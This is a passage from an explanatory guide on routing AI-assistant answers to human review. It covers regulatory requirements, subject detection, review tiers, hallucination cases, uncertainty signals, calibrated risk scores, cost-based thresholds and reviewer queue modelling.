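The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product legislation, such as the rules on medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is subject to the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030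 even without such a change.

American rules on medical software also stop short of requiring a review of every output. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, and so falls outside device regulation. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
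2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion requires software to let a professional examine the basis for its recommendations, but nobody has to record a review of each one. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis. The FDA also treats software that recommends a single treatment more strictly than software that lists options, although it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital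 stays and earlier antibiotics.

Software that gives such recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device, although other FDA policies may exempt it from enforcement. The same answer can therefore have a different legal status depending on the reader's role.

The guidance isn't binding and can change quickly. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one the FDA had issued 23 days earlier. An organisation should therefore give each legal requirement its own entry in the source register.

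### Detecting the subject

Suppose the assistant tells the employee with the headache to "take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times a day." The system can identify this as medical advice from the user's role and intended use, from labels on the source documents, from keywords, or with a trained classifier.

The user's role and the intended use are the best place to start, because several of the rules depend on them. FINRA's rule depends on the number of recipients, Article 50(4) on publication, and the FDA's guidance on whether the reader is a health professional. These facts don't appear in an answer's wording, but the system can often get them from the user's login or the tool they are using. If an occupational health nurse asks about the dose, she can check the answer herself, and a lower threshold may be enough. The employee probably can't, so the answer needs review before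 release. If a communications officer wants the sentence for a public leaflet, the organisation also has to consider the rules on published text.

The use of an answer can change after the system has recorded it. The nurse might paste her answer into a page for all staff, or someone might later copy that page to the public website. The organisation should therefore check the text again when it is published.

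Answers can inherit labels from the source documents they draw on. If an answer takes a dose from the medicines chapter of the occupational health manual, and the chapter's owner has labelled it "medication", the answer inherits that label however the model words it. The label should apply to the chapter, not the whole manual, or an answer about adjusting an office chair would inherit it too.

Labels inherited from source documents fail when an answer has no source. If the search finds nothing about paracetamol and the model supplies a dose from its training, the answer inherits no label, even though it needs review more than a dose copied from the manual. The system must not treat a missing label as evidence that the subject is harmless.

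A keyword rule looks for words or patterns. A rule for doses might look for a number followed by "mg" or "ml" near a word such as "take" or "tablet", and it would match the paracetamol sentence. Such a rule takes little computing, and a reviewer can see exactly why it flagged an answer. But it would also match "First-aid boxes must not contain 500 mg paracetamol tablets", which gives no dosing instructions, and it would miss "Two every six hours is fine".

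A classifier learns from past questions and answers that people have sorted by subject. It can recognise "Two every six hours is fine" as dosing advice if its input includes the question about a headache. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers a month contain dosing advice, and the classifier has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. It would find 95 of them, miss five, and wrongly send 198 other answers to the reviewer. A lower cut-off score for review would catch more of the five but also send the reviewer more answers without dosing advice.

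For a mandatory subject, a positive result from any of the methods should be enough to send an answer to review. If a keyword rule catches 60% of dosing advice, and its misses are independent of the classifier's, the two together would miss two dosing answers in 100, compared with five for the classifier alone. The real gain would be smaller, since both tend to miss vaguely worded answers.

The weak point of mandatory review is detecting the subjects that require it. No score can cancel the review, but if the system fails to recognise the subject, the answer goes out without review and nobody learns that it needed one. Where a whole channel needs review, such as press releases, sending every text to a person is safer than classifying each one.

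### Four tiers of review

Once the system has identified the subject and the use, it can assign the output to a tier. The public body might use these:

| Tier | When a person reads the output | Example | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Never, because an error would cost little and the reader would soon discover it | Canteen opening hours | None |
| Standard | When the score passes the ordinary threshold | The hotel limit for a trip to London | A member of the finance team |
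| Sensitive | When the score passes a lower threshold | Whether an employee on long-term sick leave still gets full pay | An HR adviser |
| Mandatory | Always, before release | How much paracetamol an employee can take | An occupational health nurse or a pharmacist |

The reviewer has to know the subject. A general editor could check the dose against the manual and approve it without knowing that the employee's cold remedy also contains paracetamol.

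An answer that covers several subjects should take the highest tier that applies to any of them. If someone asks about sick pay and painkillers in one message, the nurse needs to see the answer, but she can't confirm the part about pay. The system has already split the answer into claims for the contradiction check, so it can send each reviewer the relevant ones. An answer with no recognisable subject should go in the standard tier.

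The people who assign subjects to tiers should include someone with legal knowledge and someone who deals with the consequences of mistakes. An HR adviser may know, for example, that a wrong answer about resignation dates is harder to undo than one about pay, because payroll can correct an underpayment the following month.

### Fabricated sources in official documents

In May 2025 the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report containing fabricated sources. Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, thinks generative AI probably produced them. This is an inference based on a newspaper investigation in which experts found citation patterns typical of AI. The problem was initially dismissed as "formatting issues", but a revised version of the report later appeared.

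Anyone who had looked up each reference before publication would have found the fabricated ones, whatever produced them. A government report on public health belongs in the mandatory tier, where someone looks up every reference even if no detector raises a flag.

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

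Similar cases have become common. By 1 March 2026, a public database that Haber cites listed 979 cases involving AI hallucinations. The count can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted.

### How the signal fails

A class of subjects can be so broad that it covers almost everything. The European Commission counts public services, public health, consumer safety and environmental protection as matters of public interest, along with any economic, scientific or cultural development that might be open to public debate. That breadth may suit a rule that an organisation can satisfy with a label, but using it as a reason for review would send reviewers nearly everything that a public body publishes. If 600 of 1,000 outputs counted as sensitive and each took five minutes to read, reviewers would need 50 hours.

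A class of answers is better defined by what the reader might do as a result than by topic. "Health" would include the cycle-to-work scheme and the date of the flu vaccination session, while "tells someone how much of a medicine to take, or whether to stop taking it" covers the answers that could injure someone and leaves out most of the rest. A useful test is whether the organisation could reverse the harm after discovering the mistake.

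The opposite failure is to miss sensitive advice because it is phrased in ordinary words. An employee asks whether she can take another dose of paracetamol because her headache hasn't gone, and the assistant replies, "Yes, that should be fine." The reply contains no drug, number or unit, so a keyword rule would miss it, and a classifier that sees only the reply probably would too. The contradiction checker works better without the rest of the conversation, but a subject classifier needs either the question or the rewritten claim, which would mention the second dose of paracetamol.

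Legal advice can be just as hard to recognise. "You can wait until you're back at work to raise it" sounds harmless, but if the employee is asking about a dismissal, she could lose the right to bring a claim by waiting. To find such cases, the organisation can ask its specialists to write dangerous answers in everyday language, then test whether the system detects them.

Review can also become a formality. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer who signed the filing had read it for style but had not looked up the cases it cited, so the review did not stop the error. The guidelines on Article 50(4) exclude this kind of approval from the exemption, and Article 14 refers to a common cause, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

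A pharmacist who has to approve 300 answers in a 7.5-hour working day has 90 seconds for each, which may not be enough to open the source, let alone consider whether the dose suits the person who asked. If the organisation can't provide more reviewers, it should narrow the range of questions whose answers require review or stop the assistant from answering those questions. It can also require reviewers to record which passage they compared with the answer. A reviewer could still fill in that field without reading the passage, but an empty field would show that the answer isn't ready for release.

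## Combining the signals into one review score

An answer can trigger several signals at once. The £150 hotel answer contradicts the travel policy and relies on a guide that the policy replaced. Another answer might rely on a dormant document but contradict nothing. A review score combines the signals into one number so that the system can send the most doubtful answers to a reviewer. Answers on mandatory subjects go to a reviewer regardless of their score.

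An organisation can build the score from fixed rules, from a points table or with a model trained on past reviews.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule needs no record of past errors. It can flag an answer if any signal fires, or only if several do. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and each of three signals fires on 60% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. If the signals fire independently, the rules perform as follows:

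| Rule | Wrong answers flagged, of 30 | Correct answers flagged, of 970 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any signal fires | 28 | 138 |
| At least two fire | 19 | 7 |
| All three fire | 6 | 0 |

Under the any-signal rule, reviewers read 166 answers to find 28 errors, and each signal the organisation adds brings more false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) treats this as a problem in multiple testing, the branch of statistics that deals with how false alarms build up when several tests run at once.

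Requiring two signals would work less well in practice than the table suggests, because different errors set off different signals. If the model misreads the travel policy and writes £108, only the contradiction check fires, because the policy is current and in regular use. A two-signal rule would never flag this kind of error, however clear the contradiction. Both rules also give a dormant source as much weight as a contradiction, even though a contradiction is much stronger evidence.

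### The all-must-pass rule

Zhong and colleagues, mainly at Baidu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, use a strict form of the any-signal rule to filter documents in an AI search system before the model writes an answer. Each document scores 1 or 0 on whether its source is suitable, whether its content still applies and whether its facts hold up. The system takes the lowest of the three scores, so a single 0 removes the document. A document scores 1 for facts only if outside evidence supports every checkable claim that contributes to the answer, so an unresolved claim fails the document just as a refuted one does.

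The reasoning is that a good source can't make up for an expired rule, and that finding no contradiction doesn't prove a claim. That works for filtering documents, because the search usually has others to offer. In a review queue, each answer that fails a check takes up a reviewer's time. Suppose the checker finds 2% of claims refuted and leaves another 5% unresolved. If claims are independent, flagging only refuted claims would send 20% of 11-claim answers to review, and flagging both kinds would send 55%. At the rates in Niwa and colleagues' data, 13% refuted and 29% unresolved, flagging both kinds would send 93% of answers with only five claims to review.

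Searching again often takes less work than sending an unresolved claim to a reviewer. Zhong and colleagues use a simulator to improve their system. When a finished answer contains an unresolved claim, the simulator searches for the missing evidence and rewrites the answer, up to a set number of attempts. An assistant could do the same and send a reviewer only the important claims that remain unresolved.

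Adding the claim check to the search system raised the share of answers that passed an automated assessment by 3.9 percentage points. In blind comparisons, people also preferred the new answers somewhat more often than the old ones. But the old system had no claim check, so these results don't show that taking the lowest score works better than weighing the signals.

### Likelihood ratios and points

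A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal points to an error. It is the share of wrong answers that have the signal, divided by the share of correct answers that have it. If 25% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones rely on a dormant source, the ratio is 5.

The calculation uses odds. At a base rate of 3%, there are 3 wrong answers for every 97 correct ones, so the odds of an error are 3 ÷ 97, or 0.031. Each signal multiplies them:

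new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

A dormant source raises the odds of error to 0.155, or a 13% chance. Suppose the contradiction check flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, so a wrong answer is 12 times as likely to be flagged. If the check also flags this answer, and the two signals are independent, the odds are multiplied by 12 to 1.86, or a 65% chance of error.

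The absence of a signal is also evidence. The contradiction check finds no contradiction in 40% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.42. If it finds none in the answer from the dormant source, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 13% to 6%.

A points table replaces the multiplication with addition. If each point doubles the odds of error, a ratio of 5 is worth about two points and a ratio of 12 about four. Every answer starts at −5, because a 3% base rate is odds of about 1 to 32, which is even odds halved five times. An answer with both signals scores −5 + 2 + 4 = +1, which means odds of two to one, or a 67% chance of error, close to the exact 65%.

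The table needs an estimated ratio for each signal, which an organisation can get by counting signals in answers that people have checked. The ratio of 5 for dormancy is an illustration, not a measured value. The table lets a reviewer see exactly why an answer scored as it did. Its main weakness is that it counts the same evidence twice when signals overlap.

### When one cause sets off two signals

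Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent among wrong answers and also among correct ones. A replaced document can break both conditions. After HR published version 4 of the leave policy, staff had little reason to open version 3, which became dormant. An answer that draws on version 3 gives ten days of carried-over leave, which contradicts the five days in version 4, so the release of version 4 triggers both the dormancy signal and the contradiction signal.

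Such an answer can still be correct, because version 3 is the right source for a question about the end of 2025. A checker that ignores the date will report a contradiction anyway.

Among 10,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, the rates above mean that 75 wrong answers and 485 correct ones rely on dormant sources. If the signals were independent, the contradiction check would flag 45 of those wrong answers and 24 of the correct ones, which gives the 65% chance of error. If the shared cause instead makes it flag 80% of the wrong answers from dormant sources and 20% of the correct ones, it flags 60 wrong answers and 97 correct ones, and the chance of error is 38%. The contradiction signal still has a ratio of 12 across all answers, but only 4 among answers from dormant sources.

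Overlap can also have the opposite effect. If the check fired on 80% of the wrong answers but still on only 5% of the correct ones, the chance of error would be 71%. The organisation therefore has to count how often the two signals fire together in checked answers and give the pair its own points. When the register shows that a document has been replaced, it is simplest to give points for the replacement and ignore the dormancy.

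### The language model's own uncertainty

Token probabilities from the model that wrote the answer can be another signal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. Low probabilities for the chosen tokens suggest that the model could easily have written something else. These probabilities aren't available for some commercial models. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests calculating them with a separate open model, although that measures the open model's uncertainty rather than the original model's.

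Asking the model to state its confidence, say from 0 to 100, is easier. But *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found stated confidence poorly calibrated and sensitive to the prompt's wording.

A more expensive method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generate ten answers and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

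*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose the assistant answers the leave question ten times, saying "five days" in seven answers, "eight days" in two and "ten days" in one. The entropy is 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Most of the models date from 2023. The method's average AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a correct one, was 0.79. Entropy based on token probabilities alone reached 0.69, partly because it rises when the wording is uncertain even if the facts are not. The grouping can be too strict. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made a consistent answer look uncertain.

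### Why a copied error looks certain

All these measures test how certain the model is of its answer, which may still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed theirs for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and state that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model produced the same output all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set.

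An outdated document makes this much more likely. With the old wiki guide in its prompt, the assistant can copy £150 ten times in a row. The semantic entropy is then zero, the token probabilities are high, and the model will probably state high confidence. Repeating the question can't reveal that the guide is outdated, because the assistant gets the same text each time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) points out that most uncertainty methods treat the language model as the only source of uncertainty, although the search step adds its own.

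Retrieved text can lower measured uncertainty even when it is useless. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested two small models with and without documents. On one set of factual questions, an irrelevant document cut the Mistral model's average semantic entropy from 5.66 to 3.73. A document chosen for its relevance cut it to 3.26, so most of the fall did not depend on useful evidence. Their formula uses a different scale from the one above. They also looked at questions that a Llama 2 model answered correctly by itself but wrongly after reading search results. Its uncertainty should have risen on these questions, but with one search method it fell from 4.15 to 3.55.

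Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that depends mainly on whether the retrieved text supports the answer. The correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.72 for Llama 2 on the same questions. But it assumes the text is true. When the text fully supports an answer, the correction cuts the uncertainty score by at least 70%, so it would make the £150 answer look even safer.

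Asking the model about the document isn't a reliable solution either. Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a document as superseded or doubtful but followed it anyway.

High uncertainty can therefore add points to an answer's score, but low uncertainty shouldn't subtract any unless the register shows that the source applies.

### A model trained on past reviews

A trained model learns the weights from answers people have already checked, and it can account for overlap between signals. Bachar and colleagues, mostly at the company Zefr, built one for content moderation. A language model decides whether a text or video falls into a category such as hate or violence. A second, much simpler model predicts whether that decision is right, and doubtful decisions go to a person.

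The simple model uses three kinds of signal: measures based on the token probabilities behind the decision, such as the gap between the two most likely options; the language model's stated confidence; and whether the language model chose "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" instead of yes or no. The team also tried signals from step-by-step reasoning, but left them out of the results because asking for reasoning inflated the language model's confidence and harmed calibration.

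The method is ridge regression, which chooses weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimise:

(1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *w*·*x*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

Here *x*ᵢ holds the signals for decision *i*, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, two signals that nearly duplicate each other could get large weights with opposite signs, which would fit the training data but fail on new cases. A further step converts the result into a probability.

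The researchers compared the combined model with three single signals, all based on token probabilities. On English texts, its AUROC was 0.2 to 9.9 percentage points higher than that of the best single signal for all seven language models. The largest gain was for GPT-4o mini, from 84% to 93%. The number of its decisions sent to people fell from 331 to 148, out of about 900.

On videos, AUROC rose for three of the nine language models and fell for six. Each video test contained only 45 errors, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

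The two "inconclusive" labels help decide who should review a case. Bachar and colleagues send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers, and treat an unclear definition as a reason to update the policy. The public body could likewise have a reviewer look for the right page when the search finds nothing about hotels, but the conflict over night staff's leave has to go to HR. When the researchers removed the labels from the combined model, costs rose, most visibly for two Gemini models. The labels therefore help to predict errors, but this result doesn't show how often the language model picks the right reason.

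It is unclear how well the approach would work for answers written from documents. A moderation decision is one of four options, so its probability is easy to read, but an answer may contain a dozen claims. None of the signals recorded whether a source was current, so an organisation would have to add one that does.

A trained model would also need enough confirmed errors. The typical training set had about 3,500 examples for texts and 800 for videos, after the team discarded many correct decisions to balance the data. At a 3% error rate, 1,000 randomly chosen answers contain only about 30 errors, too few to estimate many weights reliably. A points table is safer until reviewers have confirmed a few hundred errors.

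Trained models can also become less accurate when conditions change. Farquhar and colleagues found that a trained detector did worse on question sets that differed from its training data. A new language model or a large batch of new documents is therefore a reason to test the score again.

### Checking the score with ten bins

A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are wrong. Among answers that score 30%, about 30% should be wrong. AUROC can't test this because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers, and halving every score leaves that ranking unchanged.

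To check calibration, the organisation has people review a random sample of answers, sorts them by score and divides them into ten equal bins. It then compares each bin's average score with the share of answers that were wrong. The result for 2,000 answers might be:

| Bin | Average score | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 7 (lowest scores) | 0.7% | 9 of 1,400 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 3% | 6 of 200 | 3% |
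| 9 | 8% | 13 of 200 | 6.5% |
| 10 (highest scores) | 40% | 32 of 200 | 16% |

The score overstates the risk by 24 percentage points in the top bin, where most flags come from, even though the average gap across the ten bins is less than three points. The organisation should check each bin as well as the average.

The usual fix is to convert each score to the share of errors observed at that level. Bachar and colleagues use two common methods. Sigmoid calibration fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic calibration fits a series of steps that never go down. Isotonic calibration can follow any rising pattern but needs more data. The researchers describe their scores as calibrated, but they report results for ranking, classification and cost, not for a check like the one above.

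A calibrated score can become miscalibrated when the base rate of errors changes. About 15% of the decisions in the video tests were errors. If an organisation trains a model on data with that share of errors and uses it where 3% of answers are wrong, a score of 50% means only about a 15% chance of error, provided the signals are otherwise as informative as before. Multiplying the score's odds by the new base odds of error and dividing by the old ones corrects this.

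### Training only on answers that earlier rules flagged

Past reviews can serve as training data, but they usually cover only the answers that an earlier rule flagged. Suppose the public body has been flagging every answer with a contradiction or a dormant source. In the example of 10,000 answers with overlapping signals, that rule flags 1,068, of which 195 are wrong.

Among the flagged answers, 13% of those from dormant sources are wrong, compared with 24% of the rest. A model trained on these reviews would therefore score answers from dormant sources as less likely to be wrong. But across all 10,000 answers, 13% of those from dormant sources are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. The pattern reverses because a flagged answer without a dormant source must have a contradiction, which is a stronger sign of error.

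The flagged answers also leave out the 105 wrong ones that set off neither signal, so the model can't learn what those errors look like. Reviewing more flagged answers won't fix this. The training data has to include randomly checked unflagged answers, each weighted by the number of answers it represents. If reviewers check 100 of the 8,932 unflagged answers, each should carry about 89 times the weight of a flagged one.

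## Setting the threshold from error costs and reviewer hours

A review score ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong. How far down the ranking reviewers should read depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of a review, and on how many hours the reviewers have.

### The cost rule

A review pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the cost of an error that reaches the reader, and *c* the cost of a review. The reviewer catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong answers sent to reviewers that they recognise as wrong. The expected costs are:

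cost without review = *p* × *L*

cost with review = *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Review is the cheaper option when:

*p* > *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*)

Suppose a company pays its reviewers $60 an hour and a review takes six minutes, so each review costs $6. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see and a missed error costs $200, the cut-off is a 6 ÷ (0.9 × 200), or 3.3%, chance of error. Reviewing an answer with a 5% chance of error saves $9 on average, more than the review costs, while reviewing one with a 2% chance saves only $3.60.

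At the cut-off, 29 of every 30 answers a reviewer reads are correct, and the work still breaks even. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is too loose. The rule needs a calibrated score because it uses the score as a probability.

The cost of a missed error is usually the hardest number to estimate. If the company knows only that it is between $100 and $400, the cut-off could be anywhere from 6.7% down to 1.7%. An average can also hide large differences. If 80 of every 100 missed errors cost $25 each and the other 20 cost $900 each, the average is $200. If the system can tell the two kinds apart by subject, the cut-off is 27% for the $25 errors and 0.7% for the $900 errors. The same calculation can set the lower threshold for the sensitive tier. If an error costs less than $6.67, as a wrong canteen opening time might, the cut-off exceeds 100% and a review costs more than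 the error it would prevent.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct answer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a framework for checking data that software reads from invoices and bank statements. The framework is theoretical, but it includes the practical advice that organisations should record when a reviewer changes a correct output. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of the correct answers they read, at a cost of $200 each time, the cut-off rises from 3.3% to 4.4%.

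### Three settings for 10,000 answers

Suppose the company's assistant gives 10,000 answers a week, 300 of them wrong. Two full-time reviewers have 80 hours a week between them, enough for 800 reviews. The company tests three thresholds on the same score:

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Total flags | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
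| Strict | 40% | 1% | 120 | 97 | 217 | 55% | 22 |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 210 | 485 | 695 | 30% | 70 |
| Loose | 90% | 20% | 270 | 1,940 | 2,210 | 12% | 221 |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds 478 flags, 90 of them on wrong answers. The additional reviews cost $2,868, or about $32 for each extra error flagged. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 1,515 flags, but only 60 are on wrong answers, so each extra error flagged costs about $152.

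Flagging a wrong answer saves $180 on average, because each error would cost $200 and reviewers catch 90% of those flagged. After review costs, the company's weekly savings rise from about $20,300 at the strict setting to $33,600 at the middle one and $35,300 at the loose one.

Reviewing every answer would cost $60,000 and prevent only $54,000 of losses, because the average answer has a 3% chance of error, just below the cut-off. In this example, review saves money only because the score identifies the riskier answers.

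### What the cost rule implies about hiring

The loose setting saves the most, but it needs 221 hours of review and the company has 80. If the company used it and reviewers took flags in order of arrival, they would read 800 of the 2,210 flags, and about 98 of those would be wrong answers. The strict setting flags 120 wrong answers, and reading all its flags takes little more than a quarter of the time. With 80 hours, the middle setting is the best of the three.

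Under the cost rule, more answers should be reviewed than the current reviewers can read, which is an argument for hiring. The loose setting takes about 150 more hours of review a week than the middle one. Those hours would cost $9,090 and prevent $10,800 of losses, a gain of $1,710. This small gain disappears if an hour of review costs more than $71 or if reviewers catch less than 76% of the additional errors.

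Hiring fewer reviewers may save more money. Of the 1,515 additional flagged answers, 4% are wrong, but the error rate should be higher among those with the highest scores. Suppose the 500 highest-scoring answers contain 35 errors and the other 1,015 contain 25. Reviewing the first 500 takes 50 hours and saves $3,300 more than it costs. Reviewing the rest costs $1,590 more than it saves, because only 2.5% of them are wrong. In this example, the company should pay for only the first 50 hours of additional review.

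Improving the score can also be worth more than adding staff. If the company could cut the false positive rate at the loose setting from 20% to 15% without losing recall, it would avoid 485 false alarms and save $2,910 a week.

### Why waits grow before the hours run out

The middle setting leaves the reviewers about ten spare hours a week. Flagged answers can still wait a long time, because flags arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model AI-assisted work as a queue for scarce human attention. They calculate the average wait with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result for queues in which work arrives at random:

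average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*²)/2 × *s*

Here ρ is utilisation, the hours of review needed divided by the hours available. *v* is the variability of review times, their standard deviation divided by their mean, and *s* is the average time the team takes to finish one review.

The first term, the congestion factor, is utilisation divided by spare capacity. It is 0.4 at the strict setting, where utilisation is 27.1%, and 6.6 at the middle setting, where utilisation is 86.9%. The middle setting needs about three times as many reviewer hours, but answers wait about 18 times as long.

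Together, the two reviewers can finish a review every three minutes. If every review takes exactly six minutes of one person's time, the average wait is about half a minute at the strict setting and ten minutes at the middle one. If instead nine reviews in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes 33, the average review still takes six minutes, but the average wait at the middle setting rises to about 32 minutes. These waits count only working hours, so an answer flagged at closing time also waits overnight. The formula treats the two reviewers as one person who works twice as fast, which makes little difference when the queue is busy.

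Because the queue is this full, a 10% rise in the number of answers would more than triple the wait at the middle setting, and a 16% rise would give the reviewers more work than they have hours to do.

Missed errors can also add to the workload. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an error that escapes review returns later as rework for the same team. At the middle setting, the system doesn't flag 90 errors a week and reviewers miss another 21, so 111 reach readers. If a third of them came back as complaints that each took a reviewer 15 minutes, the workload would rise from 69.5 hours to 78.8, and the congestion factor from 6.6 to 63.

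At the loose setting, the queue grows without limit. The system flags 2,210 answers a week and the reviewers clear 800, so after four weeks 5,640 answers are waiting, about seven weeks' work. A team with 233 hours a week could keep the average wait at the middle setting's current level. The reviews themselves would take 221 of those hours, so the 12 spare hours add little to the cost of hiring.

### Why overloaded reviewers check less

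Bartolucci and Vivo also ask which drafts a reviewer should check when others are waiting. Their threshold has the same form as the cost rule:

threshold = congestion cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

The congestion cost replaces the wage in setting the threshold. Every minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so a longer queue raises both the congestion cost and the threshold, and the reviewer lets more drafts through unread.

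In the paper's numerical example, a rise in the share of risky drafts raises the threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%. A reviewer would check a draft with a 25% chance of error before the rise but skip it afterwards. Drafts that are still checked get less time. By the paper's formula, a draft with a 50% chance of error gets about 46 minutes before the rise and 13 after it. The reviewer stops once the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold, so after the rise, checked drafts are released with a 32.9% chance of error.

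In this model, checking less is the rational response to a long queue, and it happens just when more of the drafts are wrong. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the numbers aren't estimates of how much less real reviewers check. The model also leaves out tiredness and excessive trust in the AI, which could lower accuracy further.

When all 80 reviewer hours are in use, the company should raise the threshold rather than leave reviewers to skim. Reading one answer then means leaving another unread, so a review should be worth at least as much as the one it displaces. If the unread answer most worth reviewing has a 7% chance of error, reviewing it is worth $12.60, and the cut-off should be 7% instead of 3.3%. Raising the threshold also leaves a record of which answers nobody read, whereas a hurried approval looks the same in the log as a careful one.

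### A fixed threshold or the top 800

The company can rank each week's answers by score and review the top 800 instead of using a fixed threshold. In a normal week, those 800 would include about 215 wrong answers, slightly more than the middle setting flags.

A fixed threshold applies the same standard every week, but the workload varies. If a batch of outdated documents doubled the number of wrong answers to 600, the middle setting would raise 890 flags, and reviewers would need 89 hours. Reviewing the top 800 instead would keep the workload constant, so reviewers would finish on time even that week, but answers that normally get a review would go out unread.

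A constant workload is also wasteful in a quiet week. Suppose the assistant gives only 2,000 answers over a holiday, 60 of them wrong. Even the loose setting would flag 442 answers. To reach 800, reviewers would read another 358 and find one or two errors, at a cost of $2,148.

Combining the two methods avoids both problems. Reviewers start with the highest-scoring answer and stop when they run out of hours or when the chance of error falls below the cut-off from the cost rule. In the bad week they stop at 800, and in the quiet week they stop early. If they often run out of hours well above the cut-off, that is evidence that the company should hire more reviewers.

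Reviewers' time goes first to answers on mandatory subjects. If the company has 150 of these a week, reviewers have time for only 650 others.

Ranking a whole week's answers works for review after release. For review before release, the system has to decide about each answer as it arrives, because the user is waiting. Its threshold can be the score that would have selected the right number of answers over the previous week, updated daily. Reviewers should take the highest-scoring flag in the queue, not the oldest, so that any delay falls on the flagged answers least likely to be wrong.

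### Ranking answers by what a review can fix

Two answers with the same chance of error may not deserve the same place in the queue. If a reviewer can correct one from the cited table in seconds but can't tell what the other should say, reading the first does more good. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by:

review value = risk × repairability × impact ÷ review cost

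This closely resembles the cost rule, which compares *p* × *d* × *L* with *c*, except that repairability replaces the catch rate. Repairability has two parts, each between 0 and 1: whether the evidence shows what is wrong, and whether it points to one clear correction.

The researchers tested the formula on 720 answers built from two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and text and the other of scientific claims. They made half the answers wrong in controlled ways and matched them in style with correct ones. They compared a queue ranked by risk alone with one ranked by review value, using the same risk score for both. In the main test, each queue had a budget of 144 reviews, or 20% of the answers.

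The risk queue left 60.5% of the wrong answers unread and the review-value queue left 60.0%, the lowest possible share when 360 answers are wrong and reviewers can read 144. But the review-value queue selected more errors that reviewers could correct. Park and colleagues measure residual exposure, the share of wrong answers that remain uncorrected after review. It was 0.881 for the risk queue and 0.716 for the review-value queue, so reviewers could correct about 43 errors in the first and 102 in the second.

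The review-value queue did better because it favoured errors that the researchers had assumed were easy to fix. In one run, it treated the five types of error as follows:

| Type of error | Assumed repairability | Assumed impact | Share left unread | Number the test counts as repairable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction, such as "rose" for "fell" | 0.81 | 1 | 50% | 60 of 60 |
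| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% | 32 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% | 0 of 120 |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% | 0 of 60 |

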